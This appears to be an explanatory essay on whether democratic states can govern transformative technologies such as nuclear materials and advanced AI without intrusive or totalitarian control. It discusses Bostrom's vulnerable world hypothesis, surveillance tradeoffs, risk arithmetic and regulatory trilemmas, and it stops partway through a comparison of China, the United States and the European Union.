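# Can democratic states regulate transformative technology without intrusive or total control?

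## What is the difference between intrusive control and total control?

Transformative technologies are those likely to change society on a large scale. The usual examples are nuclear energy, genetic engineering and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Democratic states govern most technologies through rules for firms, such as safety standards and product approvals, and leave the technology itself mostly in private hands. Some writers doubt that this is enough for the most dangerous technologies. They argue that if a handful of people could use a technology to kill millions, a free society will either suffer a catastrophe eventually or become a state that watches and controls everyone. Others reply that democracies already control some very dangerous things, such as plutonium, and have stayed democracies.

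This dispute is partly about facts, such as how well inspection works and how many people could misuse a given technology, and partly about what "control" means. It can mean that the state owns all of a material, that an official may read a company's records, or that cameras follow each citizen home. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a democracy had avoided control.

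### Transformative technology and the regulatory state

Writers on AI often use the word "transformative" loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) draws on the history of technology to define it more precisely, in terms of practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because getting rid of it now would disrupt healthcare and trade and very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. Nuclear weapons qualify, though few people ever handle one, because their invention permanently altered the calculations behind conflict between great powers. Such change ranges from a lasting shift in one important domain, through a technology that spreads across the whole economy, to an upheaval like the industrial revolution.

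These technologies are awkward to regulate because their effects are irreversible, and regulators often learn from accidents and tighten the rules afterwards. But irreversibility does not make every transformative technology a candidate for the forced choice. Electricity, for example, changed nearly everything without giving anyone the means to destroy a city. The tools of control can also be transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention that mass surveillance might irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, although they think politics will matter more than technology.

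A regulatory state governs the economy mainly through rules, licences and supervisory agencies, and leaves ownership mostly private. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1994), in *The rise of the regulatory state in Europe*, described how European governments sold state industries and then built agencies to supervise the new owners. Britain, for example, privatised its telephone and gas companies and set up a regulatory office for each industry to control prices and enforce the firms' licences. The United States had started much earlier, with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The European Union took the same path partly because, as Majone (1998) points out in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, it had no independent power to tax and spend, so its executive could gain influence only by making rules. Many scholars were sceptical of Majone's thesis at first, but according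 to *The independence of regulatory authorities* (2010), it had held up better than they expected.

Majone, following the sociologist Philip Selznick, defines regulation as "sustained and focused control" by a public agency over activities that society values. Passing a law is not enough, because the agency has to know the activity in detail and be closely involved in it. Even ordinary regulation therefore requires some scrutiny of what happens inside firms. A regulator also wants the activity to continue, so a state that wants to eliminate a dangerous technology altogether is pursuing prohibition rather than regulation.

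### Totalitarianism

Fascist Italy described its own state as "totalitarian" in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the 1950s Western political scientists applied the word to Nazi Germany and the communist regimes. In *Ideology and Terror*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished totalitarian rule from ordinary tyranny. A tyrant cuts the political ties between people so that they cannot act together, but leaves intact their private life and their capacity to work and think. Totalitarian rule destroys private life as well, and its essence is terror, which continues even after all opposition has gone. Friedrich and Brzezinski (1965), in *The Totalitarian Syndrome*, listed six traits: an all-embracing ideology, a single mass party typically under one man, a system of terror, near-complete control of mass communication, similar control of weapons, and central direction of the economy. Their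 account was less extreme than Arendt's because, according to Brooker's *Non Democratic Regimes*, it allowed for "islands of separateness", such as churches and universities, where a person could keep some distance from the regime. From the 1960s, a growing number of scholars thought the concept had outlived its usefulness, and by then theorists had produced nearly a dozen competing definitions.

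Control of weapons is only one of the six traits, and a state that owns all the plutonium in the country has only part of that one. The state in the forced-choice argument would need to see what everyone was doing and be able to step in, but unlike the historical cases, it would not need an ideology, a mass party or terror. There is some precedent for a practical goal leading to very wide control. Macmillan's *Radical Totalitarian Dictatorships*, a textbook account, raises the possibility that totalitarianism began with the war effort of 1914–1918, when governments took control of all areas of society in order to win. Preventing a catastrophe could be another such goal. Arendt's point about the loss of private life would still apply, whatever the rulers' motives.

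Even the historical totalitarian regimes fell short of total control. Brooker cites research on a German town where local Nazi leaders could make people attend meetings and show enthusiasm, though both sides largely understood it was a charade. So "total" is best understood as the end of a scale that real states approach.

### Two scales of control

"Intrusive control" and "total control" have no settled meanings as a pair, so the definitions below are working definitions. They depend on distinguishing how completely a state controls a technology from how much of people's lives that control reaches.

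A state can be high on one scale and low on the other. Before the privatisations that Majone describes, most European countries had public ownership of key industries such as railways, telecommunications, electricity, gas and water. This is close to the top of the first scale, yet post-war Britain, for example, was plainly not totalitarian. (These industries were not dangerous in the way that plutonium is, so the comparison shows only that state ownership and a free society are compatible.) Total Information Awareness, a US Department of Defense programme that the press revealed in 2002, is an example of the reverse. *The ethics of trading privacy for security* (Sætra, 2022) describes how the government would collect huge numbers of financial, educational, health and other personal records and search them for patterns of behaviour that might identify terrorists. The programme could have reached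 almost everyone, but it did not restrict any technology.

With the scales separate, four terms cover most of the ground:

- Ordinary regulation means standards, product approval, liability and audits that bind firms without continuous monitoring or access on demand.
- Intrusive control means monitoring, inspection or prior permission that enters private premises, records or conduct, but stays limited in scope and open to challenge and repeal.
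- Total control of a technology means that the state owns, monopolises or forbids it, while the rest of social life may stay free.
- Total control of society, or totalitarian control, means that the state can watch and direct nearly everyone in nearly everything, with no independent check.

Reach combines how many people a measure affects and how deeply it affects them. A driving licence requirement affects most adults, but not deeply, whereas a security clearance for work in a weapons laboratory affects very few people but may involve checks on their debts, friendships and foreign relatives.

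Sætra argues that liberty needs some security to be worth anything. But when a state pursues security past the necessary level, he says, it erodes both liberty and privacy, and this can in turn make people less secure. If he is right, a state that watches everyone may lose some safety as well as some freedom.

### Five tests for placing a measure

One difference is whom the state watches, which could be a facility, an industry or the whole population. Sætra similarly distinguishes direct surveillance, which focuses on particular people, from indirect surveillance, which covers everyone, including people who have given no cause for suspicion. Inspectors who live on site at a uranium plant may be a heavy burden on its workers, while the rest of the country hardly notices them.

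Controls also differ in whether people need permission before they act. Under a licensing rule, an activity is illegal until an authority permits it, whereas under most criminal and liability law people act first and answer for it afterwards. Requiring prior permission lets the state prevent irreversible harm, which probably explains its appeal for transformative technology. But it also shifts the burden to the person who wants to act, and an official can block a project just by delaying a decision on the application.

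Another test is whether a court or a legislature can check the controller. This problem arises even with ordinary regulators, because independent agencies make policy without answering directly to voters or their representatives. Majone proposes keeping the agencies independent while strengthening the ways of holding them to account, especially judicial review. Legal checks must also work in practice. Arendt notes that the Nazi government never revoked the Weimar constitution, and that the Soviet regime defied the constitution it adopted in 1936.

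Intrusive and total control also differ in what else the state may do with the data. Sætra distinguishes observation that nobody can use later, observation that yields evidence for a later case, and "surveillance proper", where the authorities use information in advance to prevent an act. His hypothetical infection-tracing phone app, compulsory for everyone, registers when two people stand within about a metre of each other for some 30 seconds, stores the contact on the phone for 14 days, and sends the government only anonymous location data. The app covers the whole population but gives officials little they could use for another purpose. Total Information Awareness was close to the opposite, since its value lay in combining records from many parts of a person's life. Purpose limits do not remove every harm, however. Sætra argues that people who cannot escape observation behave differently,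 regardless of who is watching or what happens to the data.

The last test is whether the measure can be ended. Total Information Awareness lost its funding after public protest, but according to Sætra a set of agencies continued parts of it, so a formal repeal may leave much of the power in place. Majone observes that no legislature can bind the next one, which makes every democratic policy reversible and therefore less credible. Reversibility protects citizens' liberty, but it seems to weaken safety when a state has to control a material that will stay dangerous for centuries.

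No single test is decisive. The table applies all five tests to four cases, as they would probably work in a functioning democracy. In the AI case, a company must notify the government when it trains a model with more than a set amount of compute, measured by the number of arithmetic operations in training.

| | Driving licence | State ownership of bomb-grade material | Duty to report large AI training runs | Body-worn monitor for every citizen |
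|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the state watches | Drivers, mainly on public roads | A few facilities and their staff | The firms that train the largest models | Everyone, all day |
| Permission before the act | Yes | Private ownership is illegal | No, only notice | No, but the state could step in at any moment |
| Check by court or legislature | Yes | Yes, though secrecy gets in the way | Yes | On paper |
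| Other uses of the data | Some, such as proof of identity | Few | Depends on the confidentiality rules | Almost unlimited |
| Repeal | Possible by ordinary law | Possible by ordinary law | Possible by ordinary law | Possible on paper, doubtful in practice |
| Placement | Intrusive, mildly | Total control of a technology, with narrow reach | Ordinary regulation, near the border with intrusive control | Total control of society, or close to it |

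The driving licence counts as intrusive because it requires a private person to get permission before doing something quite ordinary. Hardly anyone regards it as a threat to freedom, so "intrusive" describes a measure without condemning it. The state has complete control over bomb-grade material, yet most citizens never encounter it, so this case doesn't fit on a single scale from mild to total.

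The monitor is the hardest to classify. It might formally count as merely intrusive, because a parliament could vote for it and courts could hear complaints about it. But it would also track the judges, legislators and campaigners whose job would be to challenge it, and they seem unlikely to stay independent for long under those conditions.

### Two readings of the question

On a strict reading of the report's question, a democratic state must avoid both intrusive and total control. Standards, product approval, liability and audits must be enough by themselves, and the state fails if it also needs licences to use the technology, on-site inspectors or a state monopoly. This condition is demanding, because even Majone's regulators need to know a lot about the firms they supervise.

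On a looser reading, a democracy may accept intrusive control to avoid total control of society. It may even own or ban a technology outright, provided that the control stays narrow, lawful and reversible. This standard is easier to meet, but intrusive control might still be too weak for the danger, or it might be strong enough and then spread beyond its original purpose.

The same facts can support opposite answers, depending on how the question is read. Suppose that inspectors with a right of entry keep a dangerous material out of the wrong hands for fifty years, and that nothing milder would have worked. The answer is then no on the strict reading, which rules out intrusive control, but yes on the looser reading, which rules out only total control. The evidence on each technology, from nuclear materials to AI, therefore needs to be judged against each reading separately.

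## Why might powerful technology force free societies to choose between catastrophe and control?

The worry that technology could become too dangerous for a free society goes back at least to the early nuclear age. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) predicted that by 1980 people would command explosive power for which the globe was "dangerously small" and its political units "dangerously unstable". He added that experience showed that even smaller technological changes than those he expected transform political and social relationships. He doubted that an industrial civilisation would accept a ban on technology. Rather than call for the state to take control, he proposed a sequence of "small, correct decisions" from day to day or year to year as a safeguard, as quoted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*.

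Making small decisions is a safeguard only if people survive the wrong ones. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers technologies with which people may not survive them. The paper gives the most detailed argument that societies might be forced to choose between catastrophe and control, although Bostrom is more cautious about what to do than many summaries suggest.

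### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either invariably or by default. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck because nobody has been especially careful. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

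His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In reality, an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that it would be so hard to exploit. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and Szilard could hardly have persuaded them to keep quiet without telling them why. In the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, people give up glass and electricity, and the police pay informants and frequently raid private homes. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down entirely.

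The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features:

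- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. These few are "the apocalyptic residual".

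Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes", as above | Yes, it is central |
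| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive force | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first comes through relatively unharmed | Doubtful, and it could make matters worse |
| Type-2b | A great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C | Usually not, since the state can penalise polluters afterwards |
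| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and its users go ahead in good faith | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter | Hardly, because nobody intends any harm |

The source of the danger, shown in the last column, matters for the choice between catastrophe and control. Mass surveillance mainly addresses "easy nukes", where the danger could come from anyone. In "safe first strike" it comes from governments, and Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

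### Four remedies and the "freedom tag"

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technological development, changing the motives of those who might do harm, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance. He thinks restriction has limited promise. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but it can make sense to slow particular kinds of research, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, and to speed up protective ones. He also sees limited promise in changing motives, because with some technologies one person with the wrong motive would be enough to cause catastrophe. He thinks policing and governance together could stabilise most vulnerabilities.

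To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload encrypted video and audio. AI software classifies the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to an officer in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. People may remove the tag only in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

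He calculates that if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year, the state could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1% of world GDP. This price is an assumption, but he thinks the system may soon become affordable and might pay for itself by cutting ordinary crime. The tag is the body-worn monitor for every citizen described in the previous section, so it counts as total control of society or close to it.

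Bostrom also argues that a state might have to build the system before it knew of any particular danger, because construction would take many years, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within a week of publication. A government could build the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. How far democracies can be trusted with powers held in reserve depends partly on their record with emergency powers.

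Bostrom says that his argument gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, because he considers them already well known, and he does not judge whether they outweigh the benefits. He makes a much bolder claim about the case in which a discovery allowed individuals to kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. A general capacity to cope with that, he writes, would require real-time surveillance everywhere in the world.

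In practice, he suggests starting with much narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, licences for amateur genetic engineering, and a rule that customers order DNA from a few closely monitored providers instead of owning their own synthesis machines. In his notes on the freedom tag, he even mentions a version that only people on a list of "heightened concern" would have to wear. The laboratory measures are intrusive but fall far short of total control of society. However, he warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

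The choice between catastrophe and control also follows partly from how the vulnerability is defined. A technology counts as an "easy nukes" vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely under present levels of policing and cooperation, so existing safeguards are inadequate by definition. It remains uncertain whether any real technology fits this definition and, if one does, how much a society would have to change to be safe.

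### Why the number of capable people matters

The number of people who could use a technology does much to determine how tight control has to be. Suppose that N people are able to cause a disaster, that each of them tries in a given year with probability p, and that the state stops a share c of the attempts. Any attempt that the state misses succeeds. Each person then causes a disaster with probability p(1 − c), and the probability that nobody does is (1 − p(1 − c)) multiplied by itself N times. When p is small, this is very close to exp(−Np(1 − c)), which gives:

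Yearly risk ≈ 1 − exp(−Np(1 − c))

The table uses an illustrative p of one in a million. The last column assumes nothing changes for a hundred years.

| People able to cause a disaster | Share of attempts stopped | Risk in a year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 100 | None | 0.01% | 1% |

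If a million people are able to cause a disaster, society is more likely than not to suffer one within a century, even if police stop 99 attempts out of 100. If only a hundred people are able to, the risk is a hundred times lower, even if nobody stops any attempts. A state that can keep this number small, for example by guarding plutonium, therefore has much less need to watch the public. States may be able to limit access to advanced AI in a similar way, by controlling chips and data centres.

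Bostrom thinks it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million, which in a world of eight billion would be more than 8,000 people. If 8,000 people had the means and each tried once a year, and a single success was enough to devastate civilisation, the state would have to stop all but about one attempt in 800,000 to keep the yearly risk at 1%. This helps explain why he asks for "virtually perfect reliability" when a pathogen could kill billions.

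A system that sensitive would flag many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would flag eight million, or about a thousand for each of the 8,000 people it was looking for. Bostrom expects that, after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That prediction may be right, and if so, false alarms could extend control well beyond surveillance.

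The harm from each successful attack matters too. Bostrom imagines a world where a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years under present conditions. The formula gives the chance of at least one success, so it describes the risk from the pathogen better than the risk from the bomb. If devastation requires hundreds of separate attacks, a state could miss some of them and still prevent it.

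The formula also assumes that people act independently, but one attack could inspire many others. Suppose p is zero in half of all years and twice its usual value in the other half. With a million capable people and no policing, the average yearly risk falls from 63% to 43%, because the disasters fall in fewer years. But a police force that can handle one plot may miss some when there are several at once, so c could fall in the years with the most attempts.

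The value of p also varies among actors. A hundred carefully screened scientists might be less dangerous than a hundred people picked at random, while governments may see a national interest in doing things that hardly any private person would do. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, again as an illustration, the yearly risk would be 8.6%. A small N therefore protects well against rare fanatics, but much less well against actors with strong incentives, who are the problem in "safe first strike".

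### Two accounts of how technology unbalances the state

So far the state has appeared only as a share of attempts stopped. But a technology that makes individuals more dangerous may also make governments more powerful, and liberty may depend on the balance between them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described this balance in 2019 as a "narrow corridor" in which the state and society keep each other in check. On one side of it is a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to dominate society, and on the other an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order. (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state.)

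In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving governments unprecedented means of surveillance and control or by making private groups so capable that the state loses its legitimacy and its ability to govern. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock compares liberal democracy to a walk along a high wire and each big technology to a gust of wind. Computers, for instance, enabled digital surveillance and also gave people new tools for undermining governments.

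Bullock and colleagues identify three sources of this pressure. AI could take over decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, agencies could reorganise themselves around large software systems, and AI could change how citizens' wishes reach the government. The loss of discretion may matter most for the risk of despotism, since software may carry out an unlawful order that an official could refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* describes the opposite failure as the default path, with slow governments fragmenting or retreating to a few core tasks.

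However, more information does not automatically give a government more control. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a system that helped a tax department find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. In the formula, c likewise depends on what officials do after an alarm, so better sensors alone may raise it less than their designers expect.

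The corridor between catastrophe and control is narrow, but people can widen it. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards such as privacy-enhancing technologies, institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, rules that adapt as AI changes, and new forms of citizen participation. They do not promise that liberal institutions will survive, but they suggest that a free society could avoid both failures if it reforms its institutions quickly enough.

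*The Buckling World Hypothesis*, a short essay that presents the vulnerable world hypothesis as a diagram, leaves much less room for a middle course. It starts with a plastic ruler held between two hands. Under light pressure at both ends, the ruler stays straight and springs back if bent slightly. Beyond a certain force, the straight position becomes unstable and the ruler buckles up or down. In the model, the force represents technological progress and the ruler's curve represents state power.

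The simplest equation with this behaviour is dx/dt = rx − x³. Here x is the distance of state power from its middle level, positive towards tyranny and negative towards anarchy. The parameter r is the level of technology minus a critical threshold. When r is negative, state power returns to the middle after any deviation. When r is positive, state power can still rest at the middle, but the slightest deviation grows until x settles at √r or −√r.

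The essay argues that when technology is modest, power tends to return to the middle, because a tyrannical state cannot foresee every revolt and citizens lack the means to threaten the state constantly. Past the threshold, it argues, individuals can challenge the state at any time, and the state responds by tightening control, as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the state goes far enough, it becomes almost impossible to overthrow, but if it holds back, it may collapse, and its people would then have to rebuild among the dangerous technologies left behind.

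This is an illustration, and nobody has measured the two quantities, estimated the threshold or placed any country on the curve. The essay acknowledges that the model may not reflect reality and may be too deterministic, since a society, unlike a ruler, can resist a bad outcome. The model also puts state power on a single line from anarchy to tyranny, so it excludes one of the main ways a democracy might avoid the choice, which is to control a technology totally while leaving private life alone.

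### Could the controlling state be the catastrophe?

Critics of Bostrom argue that the world state he imagines, with its near-perfect surveillance, would itself be a catastrophic risk. Governments have murdered and starved people within their own borders on an enormous scale, and this state would have more power to do so than any of them. It would have to stay in power for centuries to keep watch, which would give it a reason to crush dissent and block any invention that might create rival centres of wealth. It might also fail to use its power to prevent disasters, just as many governments subsidise farming and fossil fuels despite the known harm.

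Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. He also writes that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, political progress might end permanently. He treats regimes that kill their own people as a special case of the vulnerability in which powerful actors have reasons to destroy. He suggests that a ruler with an AI police force and robot workers might have less to fear from revolt or economic collapse, but also less reason to kill.

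Bostrom answers that a surveillance system might require several independent parties to agree before it could operate, and show each official only the information needed for a legitimate task. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one during a crisis, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection against "easy nukes". But he gives no probability for either danger, and he grants that whether such safeguards would work in practice needs further study. Critics deny that mass surveillance would lower the total risk of catastrophe, and his paper does not show that it would.

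The two dangers can be roughly compared using this arithmetic. With a million capable people, raising the share of attempts stopped from 90% to 99% reduces the yearly risk by about 8.5 percentage points. The extra control does more harm than good if it adds more than that to the yearly chance of an equally bad disaster caused by the state. With a hundred capable people, even perfect control removes only 0.01 points, so almost any added danger from the state would outweigh the benefit. The critics therefore have a strong argument wherever a state can keep the number of capable people small. Their argument is weaker against measures such as licences for work with dangerous pathogens, which give a government far less power to abuse.

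Some of the same critics would rely on faster progress, which could produce defences such as cheap vaccines and better protective equipment. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. But even if scientists discovered a pathogen and its vaccine on the same day, someone would have to produce and distribute billions of doses, while an attacker would need to release the pathogen only once. There may also be no adequate defence against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones.

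### Could a state act before it needs mass surveillance?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two additions to the vulnerable world hypothesis. One is for researchers to map which technologies depend on which others, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who does not need to monitor every part because he knows which groups of parts tend to fail. Forecasters already have some tools for this, including expert surveys, patent analysis and methods for ranking technologies under uncertainty, but a full map is a long way off.

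Ćirković complains that the original paper treats invention as essentially random. This is only partly fair, because Bostrom suggests that the balls in the urn might have textures that hint at their colour, and he names several lines of research that scientists should avoid. A more serious difficulty is that a good map of dangerous technologies would also help an attacker. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk in this way, and Szilard's dilemma over whom to tell is an early example. Somebody would also have to act on the map in every country where the research could take place. States would therefore still need controls, but mapping could help them target a few laboratories or materials and leave everyone else alone.

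The other proposal is to reduce the number of people who want destruction. Ćirković argues that people's experiences can lead them into the apocalyptic residual, and that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who end up there. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, creeping surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to stop.

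In the formula, p would then rise with c. Stopping 99% of attempts instead of 90% lets through a tenth as many, so p would have to increase tenfold to cancel the benefit. A regime of terror could conceivably provoke a backlash of that size, but inspections of a few laboratories seem unlikely to. The effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. Ćirković relies on a novel and on scholarship about totalitarian ideology, and has no data on how often surveillance turns people into mass murderers.

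Bostrom doubts that a smaller residual would help much. He estimates that halving it might reduce the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5% or 10%. In the first row of the table, halving p lowers the yearly risk much more, from 63% to 39%. The results differ because the table assumes that we know how many attackers a disaster requires, while Bostrom assumes great uncertainty about this, spread fairly evenly over several factors of ten. If there are many more attackers than necessary, half of them are still enough. A halving covers about 0.3 of one factor of ten, so if the uncertainty spans three to six factors of ten, halving the residual changes the outcome in roughly 5% to 10% of cases.

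Ćirković replies that even these disasters probably require some minimum number of people working together, and that deradicalisation could at least buy time. Bostrom himself sees a use for screening while a new technology is still hard to handle, because only a few specialists could misuse it. The two writers' views are closer than they first appear. Ćirković accepts that something like the freedom tag might prove necessary in an unlucky world, but he argues that states have a good deal to try first.

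## Do the proposed trilemmas show that something must be given up?

Bostrom's argument leaves a vulnerable society with two outcomes. Other writers on technology policy start from three aims, such as safety, progress and public participation, and claim that a government can fully achieve at most two of them. They call this a trilemma. A trilemma is milder than Bostrom's choice in one respect, since a society might keep both safety and freedom by giving up something else. But they apply it to technologies far less dangerous than "easy nukes", so if they are right, most governments already have to give something up.

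Three desirable aims form a trilemma only if each pair is achievable and there is a reason why achieving any pair rules out the third. If two of the aims exclude each other, the problem is a dilemma and the third aim adds little. If nothing prevents a government from achieving all three, its job is difficult but it need not give up any of them.

### The exchange-rate trilemma

The best-known trilemma, from international economics, grew out of work by Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming in the early 1960s. A country may want a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money across its borders, and an independent monetary policy, meaning its central bank sets interest rates to suit the home economy. It can have any two but not all three.

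The reason is that investors compare returns. If money moves freely and investors regard deposits in two currencies as equally safe, they will hold both only when:

Home interest rate ≈ foreign interest rate + expected yearly fall in the home currency

If investors trust the fixed exchange rate, the expected fall is zero, so the two interest rates must be equal. Suppose the foreign rate is 5% and the central bank wants 2% at home to fight a recession. Investors can borrow at home at 2%, exchange the money and lend it abroad at 5%. To hold the exchange rate, the central bank has to buy the home currency they are selling, using its limited reserves of foreign currency. Before these run out, it must give up one of the three aims by raising its interest rate to 5%, letting the currency fall, or stopping money from leaving.

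Countries have also combined each pair in practice. Hong Kong fixes its currency to the US dollar, lets money move freely across its borders and largely accepts American interest rates. The United States sets its own interest rates, lets money move freely and allows the dollar to float. After the Second World War, many countries combined fixed exchange rates with some monetary independence by restricting the movement of money. In 1992, Britain tried to keep a fixed exchange rate and the free movement of money when its weak economy needed lower interest rates, and it had to abandon the fixed rate that September.

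Even this trilemma is weaker when investors see the two currencies as poor substitutes, and it rules out only achieving all three aims in full. A country can let its currency move a little, restrict some flows of money and keep part of its monetary independence. A government facing a real trilemma can therefore still settle for some of each aim.

### Trilemmas that rest on a mechanism

An early technology trilemma concerns fintech, the use of new digital technology in finance. In *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma*, Brummer and Yadav (2019) argue that financial regulators want clear rules, market integrity and innovation, but have long achieved at most two of the three. Yadav explains the tradeoff for each pair in The Regulatory Review. Clear and permissive rules encourage innovation but put market integrity at risk. Clear bans protect integrity but can stop useful products. Regulators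 who want both innovation and integrity end up with a complex rulebook.

The regulation of digital tokens is an example of losing clarity. In 2017, many startups raised money by selling tokens to the public, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned that many of these could be securities, like shares. Whether a token was a security depended on how a legal test with several parts applied to the facts of the offering. The commission could therefore act against bad offerings without banning all of them, but an honest startup could not be sure in advance which rules applied.

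This conflict has a plausible explanation. A simple rule sorts products by a few features that anyone can check beforehand, but with a new technology nobody yet knows which features go with harm. Any such rule will therefore let in some harmful products or keep out some useful ones. More detailed rules reduce these errors but are less clear. The conflict depends on ignorance, though, so it should ease as regulators learn. Brummer and Yadav discuss pilots, licences and "sandboxes", in which firms try out products under supervision, and some of these could help regulators learn faster.

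O'Donovan (2024), in *The regulator's trilemma*, comes closest to the exchange-rate standard because he specifies the markets in which his trilemma holds. His three aims for digital markets are privacy, competition, and innovation or efficiency, meaning better or cheaper products. He argues that a platform gains two advantages from having more users. It can offer more possible matches, such as more drivers on a taxi app, and it can make better matches because it learns from its users' behaviour. Regulators can deal with the first advantage by making rival platforms work together, so that a driver on one app can take bookings from another, but this helps much less with the second.

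The trilemma arises where learning matters most, which in O'Donovan's account is in markets where the range of possible matches is very large or growing fast, users have diverse tastes, and commercial success depends on the quality of the match. One example is a video app that recommends clips from a library of millions. If several companies compete and keep their data separate, each learns from fewer viewers and recommends worse clips. If they pool the data, the recommendations improve, but every company can see what each viewer watches. If one company serves everybody, the data stay in one place and the service is good, but there is no competition.

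This is a real argument for exclusion, but it depends on current technology as well as the market. If companies could learn from pooled data without seeing anyone's records, they might serve all three aims much better. O'Donovan also claims only that regulators cannot *maximise* all three, which leaves room for an acceptable level of each.

### China, the United States and the European Union

Two writers base their trilemmas on a comparison of the three main AI powers. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that regulation serves human rights only if three conditions hold together. The regulator must have governance reach, the practical capacity to make and enforce rules for the main developers and users of AI. It must have technological power, which requires much of the most advanced AI development, computing and data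 to be within its jurisdiction. It must also have a commitment to rights that binds both the state and the market. Risse finds that each power has at most two of these.

China has reach and technological power. Its data laws resemble European ones on paper, but they mainly protect citizens from companies and leave the state's access to data without meaningful independent oversight. In Xinjiang, the authorities have used facial recognition, DNA collection and predictive policing against a Muslim minority of about twelve million people. Risse warns against treating China as a single system. The social credit scheme, for instance, is a collection of local experiments, company rules and national blacklists. But he finds no region where institutions can check the party's power over digital systems.

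The United States has technological power because it has most of the leading AI laboratories, but according to Risse its governance is weak. Federal law covers particular sectors, such as health and finance, while AI combines data across all of them. The EU has the strongest commitment to rights but little power over the technology, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. It has some influence over foreign firms because they want access to its large market, but less over how they train their models.

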